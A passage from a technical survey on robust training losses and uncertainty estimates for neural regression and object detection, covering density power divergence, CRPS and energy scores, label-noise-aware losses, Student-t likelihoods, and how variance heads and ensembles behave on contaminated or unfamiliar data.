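With λ = 0.3, 30% contamination barely affects the error on the curve. With λ = 0.1, the loss works at 10% contamination but fails badly at 30%. Absolute error handles wrong labels on the curve fairly well, but it is hardly better than squared error on the surface, where the inputs are wrong too. Tukey's loss, a classical method that ignores residuals beyond a cutoff, is the closest competitor.

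The gains were smaller on three real data sets. In ten-fold cross-validation, the best setting of λ reduced the error by 22% compared with squared error on aircraft wing noise and on concrete strength, and by 16% on Boston house prices. Absolute error reduced it by 13%, 17% and 11%, respectively. These figures exclude the largest 20% of errors, which is reasonable if those labels are wrong, but if they are correct and merely hard to predict, a network can score better by fitting them poorly. Ghosh and Jana recommend choosing λ by the same trimmed error, so the user has to decide in advance roughly how much of the data to distrust.

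All these results concern the accuracy of the predicted values. rRNet estimates one σ for the whole data set, so it gives every pixel the same error bar. Its guarantees don't cover a variance head.

The formula extends easily to a σ for each input, but this loses some of the protection. If the network could give every label its own σ, the loss at λ = 0.5 would be lowest at σ ≈ 1.2|r|, so an outlier with a residual of 10 would get a standard deviation of 12. Hard examples with correct labels would also influence the predicted value less than under the NLL, because their gradient would fall as 1/|r|^{1.5} instead of 1/|r|. A residual of 10 would produce about a thirtieth of the gradient of a residual of 1. Memorisation also remains a problem, because once the network reproduces a label exactly, the loss falls to minus infinity as σ shrinks to zero.

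### Scores that measure distance

The NLL depends only on the predicted density at the label itself. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) instead compares the whole predicted distribution with the label. If F(t) is the predicted probability that the value is at most t, then

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(t) - \mathbf{1}[t \ge y]\big)^2\,dt = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'| .$$

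The bracket 1[t ≥ y] equals 1 when t is at or above the label and 0 otherwise, and X and X′ are independent draws from the prediction. The first expectation is the average distance from the prediction to the label. The second is the average distance between two draws, and subtracting half of it stops the prediction from shrinking to a point. The score is in the units of the label, such as metres. The energy score extends it to several dimensions by replacing the absolute values with ordinary distances between points:

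$$\text{ES}(F,y) = \mathbb{E}\lVert X-y\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert .$$

For a Gaussian prediction with z = r/σ, the CRPS has the closed form

$$\text{CRPS} = \sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z)-1) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right],$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. The derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{CRPS}}{\partial\mu} = -(2\Phi(z)-1), \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{CRPS}}{\partial\sigma} = 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}} .$$

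A label's pulls on the predicted value and on σ are both bounded. The pull on the value never exceeds 1. A label exactly at the prediction pulls σ down with a strength of 0.23, while the upward pull from a distant label levels off at 0.56.

These limits give the breakdown point of the scale. When σ is already huge, every good label pulls down at 0.23 and every distant outlier pulls up at 0.56. The pulls balance at a contamination rate of 1 − 1/√2, or 29%. Below that rate, if the good labels have a standard deviation of 1 and the outliers are distant and evenly split between the two sides, the estimate is

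$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(1-\eta)^2-1}} .$$

This is 1.27 at 10% contamination and 1.89 at 20%.

The next table compares the losses on the contaminated sample. In the columns for the value, all the outliers are on the same side. The last column shows how much more data each loss would need to match the precision of the ordinary mean if every label were good.

| Training loss | Shift in value, outliers at +10 | At +100 | Standard deviation, outliers at ±10 | At ±100 | Extra clean data |
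|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian NLL | 1.0 | 10 | 3.3 | 32 | 0% |
| Density power, λ = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 2.5 | 1.01 | 1% |
| Density power, λ = 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 19% |
| CRPS | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 5% |

With the CRPS, a distant label always has some influence on the fit, so the CRPS removes less of the contamination than a well-chosen λ does. But it has no parameter to tune and loses little of the information in clean data.

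The CRPS also handles hard examples better. When σ matches the typical residual, a label one standard deviation away pulls on the predicted value with a strength of 0.68, whether σ is 1 or 100. With beta-NLL at β = 0.5, the pull is also independent of σ. The network can still shrink σ to zero by memorising its labels, but the CRPS then falls to zero rather than to minus infinity, so a few perfectly fitted labels can't dominate training.

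### Why the assumed distribution still matters

The NLL, the CRPS and the density power loss are all proper scoring rules, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimizing any of them would reproduce the distribution of all the labels, including the wrong ones. They produce different fits on the contaminated sample only because no single Gaussian matches it, and a different Gaussian minimizes each loss. A mixture that could represent both the correct and the wrong labels would reproduce the outliers under any of the three.

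*Estimating Regression Predictive Distributions with Sample Networks* (Harakeh, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduces SampleNet, a network that doesn't assume a distribution. For each input, it outputs a set of possible values, which it learns with the energy score. Harakeh, Hu and colleagues trained it to output 100 values per input on 500 points with Gaussian noise and 20 added outliers. Some of the 100 learned curves fit the outliers. A penalty that pushes the values towards a Gaussian shape reduced the problem, but it effectively restores part of the assumption that the method was designed to avoid. When the penalty was too strong, the network ignored the data.

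That assumption is useful for estimating inlier noise, because it keeps the outliers out.

### Object detectors trained with the energy score

Harakeh and Waslander ran the most thorough test of the energy score in perception. They added variance heads to three object detectors, DETR, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, and trained each with three losses on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled categories. The heads predicted a Gaussian over the four coordinates of each box. To compute the energy score, they drew 1,000 samples from each Gaussian, which added very little computation to training.

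They tested the nine resulting detectors on COCO's validation images, on copies corrupted in 18 ways at three intensities, and on 9,351 images of the same categories from another collection, OpenImages. The table gives results on the uncorrupted COCO images. Mean average precision is the standard measure of detection accuracy, and higher is better.

| Detector | Box calibration error, NLL | Energy score | Mean average precision, NLL | Energy score |
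|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.0512 | 0.0068 | 37.1% | 40.0% |
| RetinaNet | 0.0242 | 0.0059 | 35.1% | 36.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.0049 | 0.0051 | 37.1% | 37.3% |

DETR and RetinaNet predicted wide distributions when trained with the NLL, whether or not the box was right, and narrower ones at every level of accuracy when trained with the energy score. The choice of loss made little difference for Faster R-CNN. The energy score's advantage in calibration also shrank on OpenImages, where DETR's error was 0.0331 with the NLL and 0.0167 with the energy score.

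Harakeh and Waslander trace the difference to how each detector pairs its predictions with labels during training. DETR and RetinaNet compute the box loss on many predictions that barely overlap the labelled object, while Faster R-CNN does so on very few. These poor pairs have huge residuals even though the labels are correct, and under the NLL their effect on the variance grows with the square of the residual. The explanation fits this property of the NLL, and the detector with the most poor pairs did predict the widest distributions. But the three detectors differ in many other ways, so changing only the pairing rule within one detector would be a stronger test.

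For a single residual r, the CRPS also penalises doubling the best σ more than halving it, whereas the Gaussian NLL penalises halving more. Doubling raises the CRPS by 0.13|r|, and halving raises it by 0.09|r|. When a network can't identify which boxes are poor, the NLL therefore pushes it more strongly towards a wide distribution than the CRPS does.

Wide distributions helped on badly placed boxes, those whose overlap with the labelled box was between 10% and 50% of the area the two boxes cover together. On these, DETR and RetinaNet scored better after training with the NLL, even when Harakeh and Waslander tested them with the energy score. They still recommend training with the energy score because well-placed boxes outnumbered badly placed ones by at least two to one. That is reasonable for average quality, but the badly placed boxes might matter more for a car's planning software.

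How the losses compare also depends on the test score. On shifted images, the NLL-trained DETR had the better NLL for correctly placed boxes but a much worse energy score. The third training loss, direct moment matching, trains the predicted covariance to match the squared residuals, and it produced the narrowest distributions. Their energy scores were similar to those of the networks trained on that score, but their NLL was much worse. For DETR, the loss used absolute differences, which draws the variance towards the median squared residual. Under Gaussian noise, that median is 0.45 times the true variance, which may explain why the distributions were so narrow. Harakeh and Waslander recommend reporting both scores, separately for well-placed and badly placed boxes.

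No loss corrected the variance heads of RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN outside their training range. Their training pairs mostly overlapped by 50% to 90%, and below 50% the predicted spread shrank as the boxes got worse. DETR trained on the full range of overlaps, and its predicted spread fell steadily as accuracy improved. Removing poor pairs from training can therefore protect the variance from outliers but leave the network unable to identify its own poor boxes.

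### Using what is known about label noise

The losses so far have to infer from the residual alone that a label is bad. In lidar data, the points themselves often show how reliable a box label is. Meyer and Thakurdesai (2019), in *Learning an Uncertainty-Aware Object Detector for Autonomous Driving*, use this information by treating each label as a distribution instead of a number. The label has a Laplace distribution with a known scale τ, the network predicts another with scale b, and training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them:

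$$L = \log\frac{b}{\tau} + \frac{\tau e^{-|r|/\tau} + |r|}{b} - 1 .$$

For a single label, the best predicted scale is

$$b = |r| + \tau e^{-|r|/\tau} ,$$

which equals τ when the residual is zero and is never smaller. The ordinary Laplace NLL would let b shrink to zero as the network memorised the label. With a τ of 10 cm, b stops at 10 cm. The pull on the value also fades near the label, since it is

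$$\frac{1-e^{-|r|/\tau}}{b}$$

instead of 1/b. A network therefore has little reason to fit a label more closely than the label deserves.

The loss doesn't protect against a gross mistake that τ doesn't reflect. With τ = 10 cm and a residual of 1 m, the best b is 1 m, as under the Laplace NLL. Because b includes the label noise, it will overstate the network's error if the network locates cars more accurately than the annotators did.

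To set τ, Meyer and Thakurdesai collected all the lidar points that fell on an object over time and drew the tightest convex outline around them. If the outline nearly fills the labelled box, the box is probably accurate. They used an exponential curve to convert the overlap into a scale. In their best setting for vehicles, the scale was 2 m at no overlap, 5 cm at half overlap and 1 cm at full overlap.

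They trained the detector LaserNet on 1.2 million lidar sweeps and changed only the loss. The table gives average precision in per cent. The last column also includes pedestrians.

| Label scale τ | Vehicles | Bikes | Mean of three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary Laplace NLL) | 85.3 | 61.9 | 75.9 |
| 50 cm for every label | 69.6 | 55.4 | 67.2 |
| 10 cm for every label | 85.2 | 63.3 | 76.9 |
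| 1 cm for every label | 85.5 | 63.8 | 77.2 |
| Estimated for each label | 85.7 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

A constant scale of 1 cm produced about 70% of the total gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the predicted scale away from zero, and less from knowing which labels are bad. Overestimating the noise hurt performance. The predicted distributions for vehicles were also better calibrated, though Meyer and Thakurdesai show this only in a plot and give no summary number.

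Feng and colleagues replace the overlap rule with a probabilistic model of how lidar points arise. The model treats each point as a location on the surface of the box plus measurement noise. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over the box's position, size and orientation, given the points. This distribution can show that a car's length is uncertain while the position of its rear is well known, which a single overlap figure can't show. They report that adding these uncertainties to the training loss improved a detector's accuracy.

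The model assumes that annotators choose the right class, assign nearly all the right points to the object, and draw boxes that are correct on average. It infers only the spread of the label and leaves its centre unchanged. This approach suits imprecise boxes, but a box around the wrong object violates the assumptions, and the method could assign it a small uncertainty if the points inside fill it well.

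### The same power applied to class labels

Detectors also predict a class, usually by training on cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the labelled class. This is the NLL of a categorical distribution. With p_k for the probability of class k, the density power loss becomes

$$\sum_k p_k^{1+\lambda} - \left(1+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\right)p^{\lambda} .$$

Dropping the sum and rescaling what remains gives a loss known as generalised cross-entropy:

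$$L = \frac{1-p^{\lambda}}{\lambda} .$$

The loss approaches ordinary cross-entropy as λ goes to zero and equals 1 − p at λ = 1. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^λ, which plays the same role as the Gaussian weight. If a dog picture is labelled "cat" and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.01, the weight at λ = 0.5 is 0.1. A correctly labelled but unusual cat with the same probability gets the same weight, so hard examples lose influence here too.

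Dropping the sum changes what the network learns. Suppose 20% of the dogs in a training set have the label "cat", and nothing in the images indicates which. Cross-entropy leads to a probability of 0.8 for "dog". So does the full density power loss, because it is proper and a categorical distribution can represent any mixture of labels. It therefore offers no protection against this contamination, however large λ is. Generalised cross-entropy isn't proper. For λ below 1, its best prediction is proportional to

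$$g_k^{1/(1-\lambda)} ,$$

where g_k is the share of labels in class k. At λ = 0.5 this squares the shares, and the probability of "dog" rises to 0.94.

That is closer to the truth if the "cat" labels are mistakes. But if the images are so blurred that one in five really shows a cat, 0.8 was correct and 0.94 is overconfident.

These probabilities describe a network that hasn't memorised individual labels. At that stage, mislabelled dogs make an ordinary network underconfident, since it gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 for an animal that is certainly a dog. If training continues until the network fits every label, the probability of "cat" approaches 1 for each mislabelled dog, and a new image that resembles one of them may get the same confident wrong answer. Generalised cross-entropy delays this by giving those labels a small weight at first. But the weight grows with p, from 0.1 at p = 0.01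 to 0.71 at p = 0.5, so the protection weakens as the network starts memorising them.

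## What have experiments with contaminated training data found?

Few experiments put wrong labels into the training data and then check the predicted error as well as the predicted value. Ghosh and Jana, for example, added many outliers but evaluated only the predicted values. The most direct test is a benchmark that Nair and colleagues presented at an AI safety workshop in 2022, in which a network with a Laplace likelihood withstood outliers better than a Gaussian one, in both its values and its error estimates. The result for the values is convincing, but the result for the error estimates probably depends on how extreme the outliers were. Newer comparisons favour the Student-t distribution, but they mostly use data without added outliers, and the largest gains seem to arise because the Gaussian networks used for comparison trained badly.

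### Outliers on a sine wave

Nair and colleagues compared four methods. Two were single networks that output a value and a spread, one with a Gaussian likelihood and one with a Laplace likelihood. The third was an ensemble of separately trained networks. The fourth was evidential regression, in which one network predicts a distribution over the mean and variance.

Nair and colleagues trained a network with four 100-unit layers to learn both a sine wave and its noise, which grows from left to right. The number of outliers ranged from zero to 50% of the size of the original data set. If these were extra points rather than replacements, they made up at most a third of the training data. The predicted values were scored by root mean square error and the error estimates by the interval score.

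The predicted values from the Gaussian network and the ensemble broke down at 10% outliers, as did the evidential network's error estimates. The Laplace network did best on both measures. Nair and colleagues conclude that a method's predicted value and its error estimate can fail at different contamination rates, which agrees with the theory. They don't list the Gaussian network's error estimates among the failures at 10%, but they describe them as completely miscalibrated in an example with 10% outliers.

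The ensemble's failure isn't surprising. All its members learn from the same wrong labels, and averaging them can't remove a bias that they share.

"Breakdown" here means that a score became visibly worse as the number of outliers grew. The experiment didn't vary the outliers' distance, which matters for the Laplace scale because its formal breakdown point is zero. With 10% of labels three inlier standard deviations away, half on each side, the fitted scale grows by a factor of 1.3 under either distribution. At five standard deviations, it grows by a factor of 1.8 for the Gaussian and 1.5 for the Laplace, and the gap keeps widening with distance. This slower growth is consistent with the Laplace network's better error estimates. Moving the outliers farther away at 10% contamination would show that the Laplace scale has no upper limit.

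Nair and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the Laplace error estimate, but it is wrong. They claim that the loss always rises with the scale, and in their slides they add that its first and second derivatives are bounded. In fact, the loss falls as the scale grows towards the residual. At a scale of 1 and a residual of 100, its derivative with respect to the scale is −99. If the loss always rose with the scale, training would shrink every predicted error to zero.

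Nair and colleagues then ran the methods on nine standard regression data sets, with 20 random splits of each. The Laplace network's values were statistically comparable to the other methods' on eight of the nine, and its interval scores were comparable on all nine. They describe no planted outliers in these data, so the result shows that switching to a Laplace likelihood does little harm to performance on ordinary data, but it does not test robustness.

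### Depth labels with simulated sensor noise

The perception test used 27,000 pairs of colour and depth images from NYUv2. Nair and colleagues added errors to the cleaned depths with a simulated Kinect camera. They trained a U-Net, a common network for producing one image from another, three times with each of the Gaussian, Laplace and evidential methods. They then used separate test images with clean labels to compare these networks with others trained on the cleaned depths.

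Outliers made all three methods worse. The evidential network's values deteriorated a lot, but its interval score deteriorated less. The Gaussian network's interval score deteriorated the most. The Laplace network changed least on both measures.

Calibration curves also favoured the Laplace network. The evidential curves were close to correct on average but varied widely between runs. The Gaussian network was underconfident at low confidence levels and overconfident at high ones. Outliers alone wouldn't cause this, because inflating every standard deviation would make the network underconfident at every level on clean labels. The pattern more closely resembles the earlier results for thirteen real prediction targets, where Gaussian intervals covered too many values at the 80% level and too few at 99%. Depth errors at object edges could produce it even with perfect labels.

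The design includes only three runs and no ensemble, although ensembles are one of the strongest standard methods. Simulated noise may also be easier or harder to handle than real sensor noise. If real holes mostly appear on shiny surfaces, a network could learn to recognise those surfaces and raise its variance there. Whether it can do the same with simulated errors depends on where the simulation places them. Adding an ensemble should be fairly easy, because the README copied in Ecosyste.ms' *uncertainty-robustness-deep-regression-benchmark* offers the code and trained networks, and the depth training script has an ensemble option.

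A bigger limitation is that testing on clean labels favors networks that ignore outliers. The table shows how much this matters for the earlier fits to the contaminated sample, using the mean interval score for 95% intervals, where lower is better. In that sample, 10% of labels lie at ±10 and the inlier standard deviation is 1.

| Fitted distribution | 95% interval | Score on clean labels | Score with the same 10% of outliers |
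|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | ±6.5 | 12.9 | 27.1 |
| Laplace | ±5.1 | 10.3 | 29.7 |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | ±3.5 | 6.9 | 33.1 |
| Gaussian with the exact inlier noise | ±2.0 | 4.7 | 36.8 |

The ranking reverses. If similar errors occur in use, the Gaussian scores best of the four, though an interval of ±10 would score better, at 20.

The table also shows that the Laplace advantage is limited, since even on clean labels its score is more than twice that of the exact inlier noise. The depth experiment supports using a Laplace likelihood instead of a Gaussian when some labels are bad and a more robust loss isn't available, but it doesn't establish that the resulting error estimates are accurate.

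Sometimes the inlier noise can be recovered from an inflated Gaussian variance. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) considers labels with added Gaussian noise. If the clean labels have variance u² around the prediction and the added noise has variance s², a network trained with the Gaussian NLL should predict u² + s². On very easy inputs u² is close to zero, so the smallest predicted variances approximate s². In the paper's experiments, averaging the lowest 1% of predicted variances gave a satisfactory estimate of s².

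The same subtraction could in principle work for outliers that affect all inputs equally. In the contaminated sample, the predicted variance is 10.9. An input with no noise of its own would have a variance of 10, and the difference of 0.9 gives a standard deviation of 0.95, close to the true value of 1. But a 5% error in the predicted variance would change that difference by more than half. The method also fails if the network has memorised some labels, because the smallest variances are then the collapsed ones.

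### Attacked images and outdoor scenes

Nair and colleagues also tested whether the networks trained on noisy depths became less certain on unusual test images. They created some of these with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every input value by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right).$$

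As the perturbation size ε grew, all the networks' errors increased. The Laplace and Gaussian networks' uncertainty also rose, while the evidential network's rose least. The Gaussian network's uncertainty varied widely even on images with little or no perturbation, which would make it hard to choose an alarm threshold.

The Laplace network gave a clearer warning signal than the Gaussian one, but this is a weak test of security. The attack method takes a single step, and an attacker who knew about the warning signal could choose a perturbation that increases the depth error while keeping the predicted scale low. Nair and colleagues overstate their result when they claim to improve the state of the art in detecting attacks.

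In the other test, they gave the indoor-trained networks outdoor street scenes from the ApolloScape driving data set. They report that only the Laplace network's uncertainty statistically distinguished outdoor from indoor images, and that the evidential network's uncertainty separated them least.

Streets and rooms look so different that almost any image classifier could tell them apart. A new building or a different camera would be a harder and probably more useful test. A statistically significant difference doesn't guarantee a usable alarm, because with enough images even heavily overlapping distributions differ significantly.

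The Laplace network may also have predicted wide scales for outdoor images because they looked far away, not because they were unfamiliar. Kendall and Gal's variance output was high at large depths, and it fell slightly on the opposite shift, from outdoor scenes to indoor rooms. A variance head whose output rises on only one of these shifts isn't a dependable detector of new environments.

The uncertainty measure in both tests was entropy, which complicates comparisons between methods. For the two simpler distributions it is

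$$H_{\text{Gaussian}} = \log\sigma + 1.42, \qquad H_{\text{Laplace}} = \log b + 1.69 .$$

Doubling the scale adds 0.69 to the entropy of either a Gaussian or a Laplace distribution, so a given change in entropy means the same proportional change in scale for both. The absolute levels are harder to compare because σ and b measure different kinds of average error, and outliers inflate them by different amounts. Evidential networks add another distribution with its own entropy formula. A fairer comparison would measure, for each method, how often a random outdoor image gets a higher entropy than a random indoor one, since adding a constant to every entropy doesn't change that frequency.

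### Networks with Student-t outputs

Nair and colleagues left other heavy-tailed distributions for future work. Pourkamali-Anaraki later compared Gaussian and Student-t outputs and planted outliers in one of four data sets. That data set had 1,000 training points around a straight line, with noise that grew with the input. A random 10% of the points received extra noise with three times the ordinary standard deviation.

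These outliers are mild, since only about a third lie more than three standard deviations of the ordinary noise from the line. The 100 test points came from the same process, so this experiment measures the total error rather than the inlier noise that Nair and colleagues wanted to estimate.

With a nominal coverage of 90%, the Gaussian and Student-t intervals both covered 95% of the test points, with average widths of 6.36 and 5.20. Part of this 18% reduction seems to come from training. If the inputs are spread evenly, a Gaussian with exactly the right variance would give an average width of about 5.7, and intervals that covered exactly 90% at every input would average about 4.9, so the largest possible reduction is about 14%. Quantile regression, which learns the ends of the interval directly and assumes no distribution, gave narrower intervals than either and still covered 90% of the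 test points.

The other three data sets contained only their natural noise. The table gives the average widths of the 90% intervals for the smallest and largest networks. The values are medians over 20 runs for concrete and energy, and means over five splits of the data for student performance.

| Data set | Range of all labels | Hidden layers | Gaussian width | Student-t width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
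| Concrete strength | 80 | one of 8 units | 171 | 35 |
| Concrete strength | 80 | one of 32 units | 130 | 19 |
| Building energy | 37 | one of 8 units | 49 | 8.2 |
| Building energy | 37 | one of 32 units | 16 | 5.9 |
| Student performance | 90 | one of 8 units | 198 | 6.8 |
| Student performance | 90 | three of 32 units | 9.0 | 7.0 |

Heavier tails can't explain most of the improvement that Pourkamali-Anaraki attributes to them. Student performance scores range from 10 to 100, so an interval spanning that whole range would have a width of 90 and cover every student. The smallest Gaussian network's intervals were more than twice as wide and covered 90.4% of students, so the network must have trained very badly. With the largest network, the Gaussian width fell to 9.0, and the Student-t's advantage shrank from a factor of 29 to about 22%.

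A loss that trains reliably is still useful. Under a Student-t likelihood, a very large residual early in training has only a bounded effect on the logarithm of the scale, which might explain the difference. But a fair test of the tails requires comparison with a Gaussian network that has trained properly, perhaps with beta-NLL or a separately fitted variance.

The Gaussian networks also had better coverage in several cases. On the energy data, their coverage always exceeded 90%, while the Student-t networks' median coverage was between 88% and 90%. On the concrete data, the Gaussian networks had the highest coverage with 32 units, although no method consistently reached 90%. Someone who needs at least 90% coverage therefore couldn't choose between the methods by interval width alone.

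### Student-t likelihoods in Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network learns a distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. Hsia, Heyen and colleagues (2026) trained such networks with Gaussian, skewed and Student-t likelihoods in *Rethinking Likelihood Distributions*. For each prediction, they drew several random sets of weights, then used the average of the outputs as the predicted value and their spread as the predicted standard deviation. The networks therefore had no variance head, so the results may not carry over to networks with one.

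Hsia and colleagues generated data with known kinds of noise, some of it heavy-tailed or skewed, but added no outliers. They repeated each experiment with 30 random seeds. With few data and Gaussian noise, the Gaussian likelihood tended to do best. On a cubic curve with 300 data points, it had the best CRPS for three of four network shapes. With 3,000 or 30,000 points, the Student-t was significantly better in 32 of 48 comparisons across three kinds of noise, and there was no clear winner in the other 16.

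On a harder problem with 20 inputs and five outputs, the Student-t had the best CRPS in 63 of 80 comparisons and the Gaussian in eight. Four of the Gaussian's wins came with strong Gaussian noise, where the Student-t won only twice. The other four came with noise that followed a Student-t distribution, all on the smaller data sets.

Part of the reason the Student-t wins so often when the noise is Gaussian could be that these networks estimate their standard deviation from only ten weight draws during training, which makes the estimate very noisy. In classical statistics, someone who estimates a Gaussian's mean and variance from ten observations should use a Student-t with nine degrees of freedom to predict the next one. A network with a variance head doesn't have this source of noise, so it may benefit less from a Student-t likelihood.

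The Gaussian likelihood gave lower squared errors than the Student-t in ten of 16 comparisons under lognormal noise, which has one long tail. A Gaussian likelihood pulls the prediction towards the mean, which includes the long tail and minimises squared error. The Student-t gives the tail less weight, so its prediction settles closer to the bulk of the labels. Hsia and colleagues suggest instead that the Gaussian ignores extreme residuals while the Student-t shifts to accommodate them, but the gradients of the two likelihoods contradict this.

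They fixed ν at 5 after a test in which ν = 2 did terribly, with a CRPS of 4.54 compared with 0.14 for every larger value. This isn't evidence against very heavy tails. They set the Student-t scale to

$$\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\nu-2}{\nu}} + 10^{-5},$$

where σ̂ is the spread of the outputs. At ν = 2 the square root is zero, so the scale is stuck at 0.00001 whatever the data.

In Hsia and colleagues' detailed results on two real data sets, power plant output and German electricity demand, the Student-t had a lower average CRPS than the Gaussian for 15 of 18 network shapes. Their summary table lists it as the winner for 17, but the detailed averages favour the Gaussian for two of those. On the power plant data, the improvement was only about 1% to 2% where the Gaussian networks had trained well, but much larger where they had failed. For example, the CRPS of a network with eight layers of 16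 units fell from 7.19 to 2.21. On electricity demand, the best network improved by 15%. They found no apparent effect on calibration.

Their recommendation of the Student-t as a default conflicts with a result from causal discovery, the task of inferring which variables influence which others. *Mask2Cause* (2026) compared Gaussian and Student-t losses in the same network, which had separate outputs for the mean and the spread. When the noise followed a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, switching from the Gaussian loss to the Student-t loss raised the F1 score, a measure of how accurately the method finds the true links, from 0.495 to 0.815. When the noise was Gaussian, the same switch lowered the score from 0.970 to 0.539. Causal discovery is very different from depth estimation, but this drop is too large to dismiss. *Mask2Cause* recommends the Student-t loss only when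 the data have high kurtosis, meaning that extreme values are unusually common.

### A cleaner comparison on body keypoints

The choice of likelihood affects both how well a network trains and the shape of its predicted distribution, so comparing networks trained with different likelihoods mixes the two effects. Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, separate them in a perception task. They freeze trained YOLO-Pose networks, which locate people's joints and other keypoints in photographs, and train new output heads to predict a 2 × 2 matrix for the spread of each keypoint's error. They then calibrate the same matrices on held-out images, once as Gaussians and once as Student-t distributions. The predicted locations are identical in both cases.

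On COCO photographs, the Student-t matched the actual errors best. Klushyn and colleagues planted no outliers. They attribute the heavy tails to hidden or cut-off body parts, ambiguous positions and annotation noise, but also to the loss that trained the original networks. For a keypoint error of length r, that loss is one minus

$$e^{-r^2/(2s^2\kappa^2)},$$

averaged over the keypoints, where s² is the object's area and κ allows for the label noise of that type of keypoint. Its pull on the prediction is strongest when r equals sκ. At 4sκ, the pull is only 0.2% of that maximum. The exponential is the same weight that the density power divergence gives a label at λ = 1, if sκ takes the place of the standard deviation. Such a loss protects the locations from bad annotations, but it also leaves large errors on correct labels almost uncorrected. A robust training loss can therefore make a network's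 own errors heavier-tailed, and the error estimate then has to account for them.

The Student-t calibration doesn't make the spread robust. The new heads learn their matrices with the Gaussian NLL, so a gross annotation error can still inflate the spread for every keypoint that looks similar. Calibration then adjusts the overall size of the matrices and the weight of the tails, but it can't identify which keypoints had bad labels.

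## What happens when the unusual input arrives after training?

A depth network trained on images of rooms will also output a depth and a variance for a street, but no training label constrains either number. The variance may rise on unfamiliar images, stay the same or fall. Engineers therefore often add a second signal, such as the disagreement between several networks. This sometimes helps, but disagreement cannot reveal an error that every network learned from the same wrong labels. In recent depth comparisons, a plain variance head often ranked errors as well as the alternatives or better.

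### Extrapolating a variance

The NLL is computed only at the training inputs, so training does not push the variance head to predict higher variance away from them.

*Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019) trained networks on the curve y = x³ plus noise for x between −4 and 4, then tested them on x between −6 and 6. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 3 and a network fits the curve well up to x = 4. If the network uses ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, its output is made of straight pieces and continues in a straight line beyond the last kink. The curve has a value of 64 and a slope of 48 at x = 4, so the network might predict 160 at x = 6, where the true value is 216.

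A variance head that outputs log σ² also continues in a straight line. If the line is flat, the predicted standard deviation is still 3 and the error is 19 standard deviations. If the noise had been halving with each unit of x before reaching 3, the predicted standard deviation at x = 6 would be 0.75 and the error 75 standard deviations. If the noise had been doubling, the predicted standard deviation would rise to 12, but only because of that trend and not because data are missing.

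Similarly, with image inputs, a variance head predicts a larger variance for a new scene if the scene contains features that accompanied large errors in training.

### Classifiers far from the data

For classifiers, the extrapolation has a definite direction. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved this in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number t. Once t is large enough, the input stays within one linear piece of the network, and the score for class k is

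$$f_k(tx) = t\,(v_k\cdot x) + a_k .$$

As t grows, the score of the class with the largest v_k·x increases relative to the others at a constant rate. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that depend exponentially on the gaps between them. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 0.88, and a gap of 10 gives it 0.99995. The probability of the class with the largest v_k·x therefore approaches 1.

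The theorem holds for almost every direction in which an input can be scaled, provided the network is piecewise linear with a softmax output and no two classes have identical weights in any linear piece. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only means that the input must be scaled further before the classifier becomes confident. But pixel values have an upper limit, so a photograph can't be scaled indefinitely, and the theorem doesn't establish that a classifier will be confident on an ordinary photograph of an unfamiliar object.

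The same algebra gives a weaker result for a variance head. Once an input has moved far enough in almost any direction, log σ² changes at a constant rate, so the variance usually approaches zero or infinity, and the training loss doesn't determine which.

### Disagreement between networks

If the M members of an ensemble predict the values μ_m and variances σ²_m, and the average value is μ̄, the variance of their equally weighted mixture is

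$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

The first term is the mean predicted variance, and the second is the disagreement among the members. The members agree near the training data because they fit similar labels there, but they can differ elsewhere.

On the cubic curve, suppose five ensemble members continue beyond the training data as straight lines with slopes of 38, 43, 48, 53 and 58. At x = 6 their predictions range from 140 to 180, with a variance of 200. This raises the total standard deviation from 3 to 14.5, so the error is about 4 standard deviations instead of 19. The uncertainty estimate is much better but still overconfident, because all five lines stay below the true curve. At x = 8 the error is 256, or 9 standard deviations. Disagreement between members can therefore flag an unfamiliar input without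 giving the right size for the error.

Wrong labels in the training data are harder to detect from disagreement between ensemble members. Suppose each member trains on its own random draw of 1,000 labels from the earlier sample, in which 10% of the labels are too high by 10. Every member's prediction settles near 1.0 instead of 0, and the members differ by only about 0.1. With 100,000 labels each, they differ by about 0.01 and are still off by 1.0. The outliers inflate the predicted variances enough to cover this error, but the disagreement between members does not reveal it.

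Disagreement between ensemble members can reveal a wrong label when only one member has memorised it. If five networks train on separate fifths of the data, and one predicts 10 where the others predict 0, their predictions have a standard deviation of 4. Ensemble members usually train on the same data, though, which removes this benefit.

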